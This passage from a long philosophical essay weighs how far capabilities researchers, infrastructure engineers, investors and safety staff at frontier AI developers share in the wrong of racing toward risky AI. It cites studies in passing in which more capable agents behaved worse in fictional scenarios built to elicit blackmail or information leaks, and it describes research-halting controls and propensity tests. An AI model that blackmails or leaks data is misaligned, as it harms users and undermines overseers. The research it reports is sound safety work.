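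| Racing to build it before rivals do | Executives who set the pace, and any investors who help them set it | Most researchers and engineers, chip makers |

An engineer who runs the servers for a finished model is a contributor in the first row and a co-principal in the second, although her work is the same. Since Lepora and Goodin hold every co-principal fully responsible, the second description would make her as responsible as the chief executive. The same problem arises in classifying the mechanic who fuelled the planes for the bombing of Dresden.

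Whether employees count as co-principals or contributors also depends on who is treated as the principal. If it is the company, many employees are co-principals, because the company trains a model largely through what they do on its behalf. If it is the executives, most employees are contributors, because they are carrying out someone else's decision.

The industry as a whole is a less convincing principal. Lawford-Smith denied that consumers could be the principals in sweatshop injustice because they can't make decisions as a group. A handful of companies could do so more easily than millions of shoppers. The Next Web reports that the developers signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman refers to an agreement to establish safety standards. But signing a letter takes much less coordination than deciding together what to train. It makes more sense to treat each company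 as the principal in its own wrong and as a contributor to its rivals' haste.

The most workable description defines the wrong by what the wrongdoers do to their victims, as suggested earlier. On that description, a company exposes people to the risk by deciding to train and deploy dangerous systems. The executives who make that decision are co-principals, and capabilities researchers, infrastructure engineers and investors are contributors. A researcher who leads a training run remains a doubtful case, like the getaway driver. Some people may be both co-principals and contributors, such as a chief scientist who does capabilities research and helps decide what the company trains.

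### How much better methods matter

Capabilities researchers mostly contribute better methods, so the size of their contribution as a group depends on how much progress comes from methods rather than computing power, or compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's compute, developer and release date to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

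Most of the gain at the frontier came from growth in compute. The top models' training compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while methods shared across the field made compute about 7.5 times as effective. Together, these produced a 37,500-fold gain. Compute accounts for about 81 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. Methods mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute that the main developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

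Other evidence suggests that methods play a larger role. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods made compute four to eight times as effective each year, though some of its estimates are consistent with anything from no gain to a tenfold one. On Mertens and colleagues' figures, the yearly gain was between three and four times. They also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which leaves out much of the work developers now do after that training. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from this later work, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

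The pattern changed again in 2026. OpenAI published figures showing how well 13 models predicted unseen OpenAI code after only their initial training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power it already had. If gw is right, the jump reflects a backlog of methods and compute, and crediting it all to the people working there in 2026 would be a mistake.

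A few ideas account for most of the measured progress in AI algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual improvements removed to measure how much compute each one saved. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain they would have given if their effects had multiplied. Two larger changes accounted for 88 per cent of the total gain the researchers reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. These results are extrapolated from models far smaller than any that developers now sell, but they suggest that a typical capabilities researcher adds little,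 while an exceptional one adds a great deal.

Both of those changes save more compute as models get larger, which makes it hard to divide the credit between researchers and engineers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run four times as efficient. Most of that method's value depends on somebody building the larger computer, which would achieve much less without the method. The same difficulty arose with Sartorio's bean dish. The 80 to 90 per cent that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute is therefore not the infrastructure engineers' share of the blame.

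### When AI systems do the research

AI models now do some of the work of capabilities researchers. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. It also reported that Pachocki considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

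Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, with about the same information a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and less well at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with newer models, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch isn't an AI developer, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work at one, but the results suggest that models write much of the code while people still choose what to try.

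There is some doubt about how much coding agents have sped up AI development so far. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that continues into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, before AI agents could do much programming. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and many people credit coding agents. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was just late to adopt the large-scale reasoning training that had already sped up OpenAI.

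A researcher who hands work to a model is still part of the causal chain. In Bazargan-Forward's example, a man is as liable for a killing when he builds a machine to do it as when he asks a friend. Likewise, a researcher who tells a model to find a better training method is responsible for what she started. Delegating to models does change how much she contributes. She may get far more done by directing twenty agents, but if her own job was routine coding, less depends on her because a model could probably have done it.

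Improving a model that does research also has further-reaching effects than improving one that doesn't, because it speeds up work on the next model. Some of today's capabilities research therefore has the same locking-in effect as the legislator's vote, even if any disaster is several models away. Kaplan wants to keep this process of using models to develop their successors under human oversight.

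### Infrastructure engineers and outside suppliers

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If compute drives most frontier progress, the people who provide it are collectively indispensable. But "compute" covers chips, buildings, electricity and the money that pays for them, as well as the work of a developer's own engineers.

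Comparing what a developer spends on computing and on salaries doesn't measure its engineers' contribution. If a company spent four dollars on computing for every dollar on staff, that would show how much hardware it needs, but most of the four dollars would go to chip makers, builders and power companies. A better measure is how much less the same hardware would do without the engineers. If a team raises the share of time that the chips are doing useful work from 40 to 50 per cent, the company gets a quarter more computing from the same purchase. Getting the system to run at all is a larger contribution, but many qualified teams could do it.

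A chip maker is further from the wrong than an engineer who starts a training run, because it may sell the same product to hospitals, weather forecasters and every AI developer, and often has little say over how buyers use it. However, a supplier with few competitors may be much harder to replace than any single employee, and by serving all the developers it can contribute to the whole race. A cloud company that builds and operates a computing centre for one developer is more like an employee, since it knows who the user is and can continue or stop the service.

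Infrastructure work can increase or reduce the risk from AI. The Next Web puts the compute used by OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20 per cent. An engineer who builds computing systems for monitoring does the same kind of job as a colleague who speeds up training, but contributes differently to the risk.

### Investors

Investors supply the money that buys compute, so their collective contribution is also very large. Individual investors' contributions differ greatly depending on what they buy. Someone who buys newly issued shares gives the developer money to spend, but the developer receives nothing when someone buys shares from an existing holder.

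Suppose a developer raises $10 billion and one fund supplies $100 million, or 1 per cent. If other investors had offered $12 billion, the developer would have raised the full amount without the fund, so the fund's refusal would have changed very little. If the fund instead buys $100 million of shares from an early employee, it has an indirect effect at most. An active market for the shares makes it easier to recruit staff who expect to sell theirs, and a higher share price lets the company raise more money later while selling fewer shares. One purchase can contribute to both, but it helps the developer much less than $100 million in new capital would.

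The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading towards stock market listings. A company that sells new shares when it lists raises capital, but most later trades in its shares are between investors. After a listing, a person whose pension fund tracks the market may own part of an AI developer without having chosen to, which makes her contribution barely voluntary as well as tiny.

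Investors can contribute influence and computing time as well as money. An investor with enough votes to appoint directors can influence how fast the company moves and can become a plan-maker, while one with non-voting shares can only buy, hold or sell. A cloud company can invest computing time instead of cash, or invest cash that the developer has agreed to spend on the cloud company's own servers. It is then both investor and supplier, and assessing the two roles together avoids counting the same computers twice.

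### Would others do the work anyway?

A developer's staff and investors can all say that the technology would arrive without them. The evidence partly supports this claim for companies. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and Google's best scored 166. Hong reports that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied at the top of the index. If either company had closed that month, the other would still have been selling a model of about the same ability.

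Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about 4.4 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

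These lags are an imperfect guide to what would happen if a leading company stopped. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer. Followers may also learn from the leaders' publications and products, so a follower that is three months behind today might need much longer than that to reach the leaders' current level alone. Even a three-month delay could be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

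The near tie is also a weaker excuse for racing than for releasing a dangerous model. A company that releases such a model can say that its rival would have released one too. But a race requires close rivals, so a company that keeps up with the leader helps create the situation it cites in its defence. The leading developers are in the same position as the town's arms dealers. Each can use the others as an excuse, although together they could slow the race considerably.

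Replaceability varies more among staff. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that somebody else would soon have found most small improvements, or that the field could have managed without them. The inventor of a major new method is harder to replace, but when she takes the job, she and her employer may not know that she will invent one. A fair estimate of her contribution should therefore include a small chance of a large effect. An engineer with rare experience of very large computing systems may be harder to replace than an average researcher. A capabilities researcher who resigns to join a rival hardly reduces the total amount of capabilities research.

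Anyone with a large salary or a profitable shareholding has a motive to overestimate how easily others would replace them, as does an arms dealer who wants to make a sale.

### What a contributor can take back

How a company releases a model largely determines whether it can take the model back. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict it, change it or switch it off. But once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them or stop anyone from running them or removing their safeguards. In 2026 the US government considered banning the release of weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla, so developers can still choose whether to release them.

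Companies have also made it easier to stop models during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protections at each stage from training to release, starting with sealed-off environments for models under development. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output, including output for training and evaluation. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down.

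This makes OpenAI's research easier to interrupt, but the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to act. Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done, and the system can't stop a copy outside the company's control. The people who trained the model would also still know how they did it.

That last limit applies mainly to capabilities researchers. Published methods spread much as published weights do, and Mertens and colleagues' figures show how quickly shared and private improvements have made older capabilities cheaper to reach. A method kept inside one company is easier to contain, though staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Infrastructure is more reversible in principle, because the owner of a data centre can switch it off or use it for something else, but a company that has borrowed heavily to build one has a strong reason to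 keep it in use. An investor can sell her shares, but unless the company buys them back, they pass to someone else and the company keeps the money she invested.

### What each group can be expected to know

Blame also depends on what each contributor knew or should have known. Capabilities researchers almost certainly know that they are contributing, because their job is to make models more capable. They also see results before the public does. For example, the OpenAI data that Mowshowitz discusses include an internal model that outperforms GPT-6.2, the best model on sale. But access to information varies within a company, and a junior researcher may know little about the tests on a model she helped to train.

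Infrastructure engineers know what their systems are for, but they may never see the results of a safety test. Ignorance of a result could excuse an engineer who kept a training run going when only senior staff knew that the model had behaved dangerously. Not knowing that the work carries serious risk is a poor excuse, because the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic discuss that risk in public. It is also a poor excuse for a supplier that builds a computing centre for one developer, but a better one for a manufacturer whose parts reach developers through several other companies.

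Large investors can ask for information before they invest, and Lepora and Goodin would blame them for failing to ask about a danger worth investigating. A small shareholder can't question the executives, but a listed company has to publish an account of its main risks. She can be expected to know what it says if she chose the shares herself. A saver whose pension fund bought the shares for her has much less reason to read it.

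A researcher can know about a risk without knowing that it is wrong to impose it. She may accept that disaster is possible but believe, after studying the critics' arguments, that her employer's safeguards make it unlikely enough to make the risk acceptable. If the critics are right, she is mistaken, but under Lepora and Goodin's threshold she bears blame only if her mistake is culpable. Her mistake is easier to call culpable if she avoided the arguments because she liked her job, and harder if she examined them carefully and the experts she consulted disagreed. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which leaves more room for honest disagreement.

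## Whether safety staff contribute to the wrong

Safety staff mean to reduce the danger from AI, but good intentions don't rule out complicity. If developers are wrong to expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, safety work could contribute to that wrong by making the developers' products more useful, reassuring regulators and the public, attracting recruits or removing obstacles to release.

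### Methods that make products more useful

A safety method contributes a lot to the wrong if it greatly improves a product and the developer would not soon have found a substitute. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began partly as safety research and later helped make chat products possible.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, then the company's main language model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers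 inside a model, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. Training that larger version took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The comparison measured which answers people liked, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better than the large one. The training even lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests until the team adjusted the method. But customers pay for answers they like, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models.

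The gains in safety were more mixed. When it had to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but its answers were far more toxic than GPT-3's when told to be toxic. In most cases it followed the user's instructions even if doing so could cause harm.

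How much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI is guesswork. In early 2023 one of the researchers who had developed the method defended the work, arguing that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. The researcher added that safety researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures. A critic replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The two came closer after agreeing that this might be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's total investment. The researcher guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

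Even the larger figure is for the whole product, and RLHF was only part of it. But a few weeks could matter if the harm is great enough. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing advanced AI forward by four weeks would raise it by about 0.08 points, and sixteen weeks by about 0.3. To reduce the risk overall, the research would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than that.

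### Whether safety scores show safety

Safety results can falsely reassure people if they mostly reflect how capable a model is. To test for this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 standard tests into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their capability ranking. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to look safer.

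| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
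| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore improve its scores on the first three tests by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Their study is evidence that safety scores can give false reassurance. It does not show that safety research is capabilities research under another name, as is sometimes claimed, because it compares finished models and does not measure how any piece of safety research affected a model's abilities.

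Later work suggests that the difference between capability and safety is clearer when models act on their own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher knowledge scores did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks. The correlation in those scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40, so the relationship may be weak. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

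Those differences may come from developers' safety work, though the comparison can't establish the cause. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, provides more direct support. It reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. If so, some safety staff achieve something that capabilities researchers would not have done by accident.

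A bad test can still mislead a regulator. Wang and colleagues examined a test that asks models to spot unsafe conduct in records of agents' actions. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Newer tests try to isolate a model's willingness to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, gives a model a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task, makes the safe tool fail every time, and steadily increases the pressure to finish.

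### Reassurance and recruitment

Good evidence that safety staff contribute by reassuring people would be a regulator who dropped a rule, or an investor who put in money, because of their work. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen claims that looking serious about safety helps developers lobby politicians, sell to consumers and recruit idealistic capabilities researchers. The claim is plausible, but Ellen offers no data for it. Anthropic used its risk report to argue against a pause, which shows a developer relying on safety work to justify carrying on, but not that Anthropic would have paused without the report.

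Recruitment would be easier to study. Researchers could ask capabilities staff why they joined, or compare applications to a company before and after it lost its safety team. They could make that comparison at OpenAI, which dissolved its "superalignment" team in 2024 after several senior members resigned.

The existing evidence is anecdotal. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers advice organisation, mentions companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. If this is common, the safety team helps to staff the rest of the company. The evidence of a contribution would be stronger if those applicants would not otherwise have applied.

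### Clearing a model for release

Safety staff contribute to a release if the company would have held the model back without them. Suppose releasing a model with a dangerous flaw would carry a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safety researcher partly fixes the flaw, lowering the risk to 2 per cent, and the company releases the model. If the company would have released it anyway, she has cut the risk by a third. But if it would have held the model back without her fix, she has helped raise the risk from zero to 2 per cent.

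Usually she can't be sure whether the company would have released the model without her work. Her work lowers the expected risk only if the likelihood of that was more than two-thirds, because two-thirds of 3 per cent is 2 per cent. If the likelihood was 90 per cent, her work lowers the expected risk from 2.7 to 2 per cent. If it was 50 per cent, her work raises the expected risk from 1.5 to 2 per cent.

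The same example shows why Lepora and Goodin separate blame from the question of what was right on balance. At 90 per cent, the release depends on her fix in one case in ten, so her centrality is 0.1 and she is a contributor. The harm she can expect to prevent is a reason to do the work, and here it makes the work worth doing unless she has a better option, but it doesn't cancel her contribution.

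Evidence on whether safety staff contribute to the wrong would have to come from inside companies, such as records showing that a company held a model back for a safety fix and then sold it. Rules that make safety documents a condition of further training, like those OpenAI has called for, would create such records. The rules would also make safety staff more central, since a company that obeyed them could not continue training without the staff's work.

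### The case against working inside

Some critics tell every software engineer who asks about a job at a leading developer not to take it, even if the job is in safety. They accept that developers have produced valuable safety research, but they argue that companies under pressure to improve their models will use any safety result that helps them do so. In their view, most safety work at these companies makes further scaling possible, or excuses it, while the hardest problems of alignment remain unsolved. They don't expect one more researcher to make much difference to this.

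They are also sceptical of insiders who hope to sound the alarm. Companies may restrict the most important information to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an expert may not persuade a politician. Insiders may therefore keep waiting for clearer proof until it is too late to act.

Ellen adds that managers can reassign safety staff, who must then comply or lose their jobs, to work they never signed up for. Ellen had heard that Google was making safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini models, but could not confirm it.

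These arguments identify real ways safety staff can contribute to the wrong, but they rely heavily on what a company could do with safety research. RLHF is a strong example of safety research that a company did put to commercial use. It would be a mistake to assume that every safety method has been as useful, just as it would be to judge every capabilities researcher by the inventors of the transformer.

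One reply to Ellen was that if a safety-minded person refused a job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety would take it. The company would still use its safety team for publicity, and fewer people inside would argue for caution. Ellen answered that this reply considers only one person's choice. If career advisers and the wider safety community stopped recommending these jobs, the company would lose an endorsement that no individual could withdraw by refusing a job. The disagreement resembles the problem of the replaceable arms dealers.

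### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help write the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) accepts much of the critics' case. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. So he could not plead ignorance under Lepora and Goodin's threshold. If his work contributes to the wrong, he has to justify doing it, and his essay tries to do so in unusual detail.

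He thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it helps speed up the race, because a leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set standards for the industry and support regulation. But his case doesn't depend on this, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall if her own work counteracts that harm.

Carlsmith also distinguishes whether joining would have good results from whether it is permissible. His case for permissibility rests mainly on a strong intuition that certain safety researchers he knows are right to work where they do. That won't persuade someone with the opposite intuition, and people tend to judge their friends kindly. His argument about results is stronger, though it needs evidence about what those researchers have changed.

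Carlsmith concedes that his move could signal more approval of Anthropic than he feels, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent that. He also secured the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. His shares in the company troubled readers more. One objected that nobody who helps to judge whether Claude is safe should stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real but that he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own and his family's security. A financial stake doesn't mean that he shares a wrongful purpose, but it gives him a reason to underestimate his contribution to any wrong.

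80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated" in a guide last substantially revised in August 2024. It recommends avoiding most jobs at these companies unless one really trusts the leadership, but counts some safety, security and governance jobs among the best ways to reduce the risk. It accepts that alignment research can speed up AI, but guesses that much of it still lowers the risk on balance. It gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the job. A company presumably expects the person it chooses to do the job better than the next candidate would, which makes things worse if the job is harmful.

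This reasoning also helps the safety researcher's case, because if her work is beneficial, the world loses something when a weaker candidate does it. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which addresses people already at these companies, describes how OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments when employees raised concerns about its political activities. That is evidence that staff can influence a developer, though changing its political conduct is easier than stopping a profitable release.

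### How far the comparison with aid agencies goes

Like the aid agencies in the camps around Goma, safety staff help people in danger by working within a system that wrongdoers control. In both cases the help may also strengthen the wrongdoers, and whether to stay depends on how much the helpers can change. A safety team that has objected to several releases but never delayed one is in much the same position as the Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières when it withdrew from the camps.

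But the agencies were independent of the army, with their own money, managers and purpose, and the French section could leave and say why. Safety staff are paid by the company they are trying to restrain, often partly in shares, and it decides what they work on. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

The cases also differ in how the wrongdoers obtained the help. The militias diverted food that agencies had meant for refugees. A developer normally owns what its staff invent, so it diverts nothing when it uses a safety method to improve a product. An employee should expect this use from the start, which makes it harder for her to say that she could not have foreseen her contribution.

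The comparison also makes the benefits of safety work look more certain than they are. Nobody can count the catastrophes that safety research has prevented the way doctors in Goma could count the patients who survived cholera. On the other hand, safety staff hope to protect the same people the developer puts at risk, while aid to the camps also endangered people it did not help.

Moltke and Lösener, the two lawyers in government posts under the Nazis, may be a closer comparison. Safety staff who mainly warn and object are more like Moltke, and those who improve the product to make it safer are more like Lösener, who helped draft the laws he was trying to narrow. The comparison is only about how they contribute. Lösener also shared some of the regime's aims, but this implies nothing similar about safety staff.

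### Different kinds of safety staff

A safety lead who can block a release has the most power to prevent harm, but she also bears the most responsibility when she approves a wrongful release. If the company cannot release a model without her consent, her consent is part of the decision to expose people to the risk, so she is a co-principal with the executives whenever the release is wrong. If they can overrule her, she is at most a contributor, and if she clearly objects, she may contribute nothing. Giving safety staff a real veto is still a good idea, though it makes them more than advisers.

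The clearest contributors are people whose methods go into products, such as those who train models to follow instructions. Carlsmith is probably one too, since Forethought, a research organisation, lists his current job as work on Claude's constitution. How much blame they deserve depends partly on when they did the work. In 2017 a researcher could reasonably have expected human feedback to have little commercial value. After InstructGPT, anyone developing a similar method should expect their company to sell it.

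Staff who only study risks can best claim that they contribute nothing to the wrong, especially if they publish what they find and their results never improve a model. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its users may give regulators a reason to act. But Ellen warns that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A company could also publish the reassuring studies and hold back the rest, and the team would then mainly be helping to reassure people. And once managers make a risk study a condition of release, the people who write it, whatever they originally intended, help clear the model for release.

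## The ranking of the four groups and how well it holds up

A ranking of the four groups has to start with a typical member of each. Suppose a company wrongs people by exposing them to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, and four people contribute to that wrong. A senior capabilities researcher leads a team that improves training methods. A safety researcher develops ways of making models behave well, which the company uses in its products. An infrastructure engineer keeps the computers working during training. A lead investor supplies the largest share of a funding round and sits on the board. The ranking excludes the executives because they are co-principals.

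The table scores each person from 0 to 100 on the six dimensions of contribution. The scores are invented to show how the formula works.

| Dimension | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 20 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Proximity | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Irreversibility | 60 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Temporality | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
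| Planning role | 60 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Responsiveness | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 61.7 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 41.7 |
| **Average with half the weight on centrality** | 45.0 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 41.0 |

### Why each person gets these scores

The investor has the highest centrality because smaller investors often follow a lead investor, so her refusal could shrink or delay the whole round. Somebody else would soon find most of the capabilities researcher's improvements, but she has a small chance of finding a major one. Many people could do the engineer's job, though replacing her would take the company some time. The safety researcher scores lowest because the company could usually release its model using a simpler method than hers.

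Lepora and Goodin's ratio would probably put all three of the employees' centrality scores close to zero, since a large company would go ahead without any one employee. The scores given here are higher because they partly reflect how much each person adds.

The capabilities researcher ranks highest on proximity because her methods go straight into the next model, and the main remaining choice is whether to release it. The engineer is slightly further away because researchers decide what to train on her machines. Managers must decide whether to use the safety researcher's method and whether it makes the model fit for release. After the investor pays, the company still has to hire people, buy chips, and train and release a model.

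The investor scores 70 for irreversibility because she can't recover money the company has spent. A training method is hard to unlearn, but a company can sometimes keep it secret, so the capabilities researcher gets 60. The company can switch off the engineer's machines. It can also withdraw a safety method that turns out to give false confidence, although colleagues will remember how the method worked.

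This section uses Lawford-Smith's reading, under which temporality depends on whether someone contributes repeatedly. The three employees contribute every working day, while the investor takes part in a few funding rounds.

A senior capabilities researcher helps choose what the company trains, so she scores 60 for planning. The investor can influence pace and budget from the board, but she leaves the technical plan to others. The safety researcher may influence the conditions for a release. The engineer mostly builds what other people specify.

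On responsiveness, the capabilities researcher adjusts her work constantly, because she uses the results of each experiment to plan the next. The safety researcher responds to new problems in each model, and the engineer responds to breakdowns. The investor can react at board meetings or when the company next asks for money.

### How much depends on the weights

With equal weights the investor comes last. If centrality counts for half the total and the other dimensions for a tenth each, she comes second and the safety researcher comes last.

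The engineer and the safety researcher never rank above the capabilities researcher, whatever the weights, because neither outscores her on any dimension. They could tie with her only if temporality were the sole dimension that counted. The investor's rank depends on the weights, because she scores higher on centrality and irreversibility and lower on everything else. If centrality is given more weight and the remainder is divided equally among the other dimensions, she passes the engineer when centrality gets about 24 per cent of the total, the safety researcher at 25 per cent, and the capabilities researcher at about 58 per cent.

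The order of the other two, the safety researcher and the engineer, does not matter much, because the safety researcher leads by only 0.8 points. With equal weights, raising one of the engineer's scores by 10 points would raise the engineer's average by 1.7 and reverse the order. The capabilities researcher leads the safety researcher by 16.7 points, so closing that gap would take 100 extra points across the six dimensions.

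The next table keeps the same scores except where it says otherwise and changes how the formula treats them.

| Assumption | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 61.7 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 41.7 |
| Equal weights, without proximity | 60.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights, with 80 for everyone's temporality | 61.7 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
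| Centrality (as a percentage) of the average of the other five | 14.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 16.8 |

The investor rises to second if we leave proximity out, as we should if the probability of the wrong already accounts for later choices. She also comes second if we follow Luban in taking temporality to be about whether the wrong is still going on. If it is, all four groups should get the same score for temporality.

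Multiplying by centrality puts the investor first. This rule gave a more sensible result than averaging for the sweatshop shopper and the militia's engineer, so a surprising answer here isn't enough reason to reject it. But her rank depends heavily on her centrality score of 40. If other investors had already offered more than the company needed, her centrality might be 1. She would then score 0.4 and come last under this rule, as well as under both sets of weights.

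The safety researcher's second place with equal weights is also doubtful. *On complicity and compromise* connects responsiveness with trying to make the plan work, but some of her adjustments slow the plan or give the company a reason to stop. Counting those adjustments would mean blaming her for responding quickly to danger, which is her job. If only half of her adjustments help the plan, her responsiveness score should be 35 instead of 70, which lowers her average to 39.2, below the investor's.

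### Knowledge and the company's mission

The scores so far cover only contribution. The framework multiplies contribution by responsibility, which depends partly on what people know, so knowledge can also change the ranking. Safety staff may know the most about the danger, since they run the tests and see results that many colleagues don't. Many also took the job because they thought the danger was serious, so they can hardly claim to have overlooked it.

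A safety researcher may understand the danger better than anyone and still believe her work only reduces it. A capabilities researcher may know she is contributing to it but think the risk is acceptable. It isn't obvious which of them should score higher on responsibility.

If the safety researcher is fully responsible and the weights are equal, the capabilities researcher's responsibility would have to be below 0.73 for the safety researcher to rank first in blame. That is a large reduction for someone whose own employer discusses the risk in public. Avoiding the safety team's reports wouldn't reduce her responsibility either, because the rule in *On complicity and compromise* covers what people could and should have known. Some capabilities researchers have considered the question carefully and think their work is worth doing despite a substantial probability that it is a terrible mistake.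 They may have a justification, but they can't claim they didn't know about the risk.

A much smaller difference in responsibility could reverse the order of the safety researcher and the engineer. With half the weight on centrality, the engineer leads by 32.5 to 31, so she falls behind if she is less than about 95 per cent as responsible as the safety researcher.

Pressure from an employer probably won't change much. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of an engineer who will lose her job unless she helps build an oppressive system, and classes her as a collaborator. Coercion could reduce her blame, but a threat of dismissal is weaker when the person can easily find other work, as many senior staff at AI developers can.

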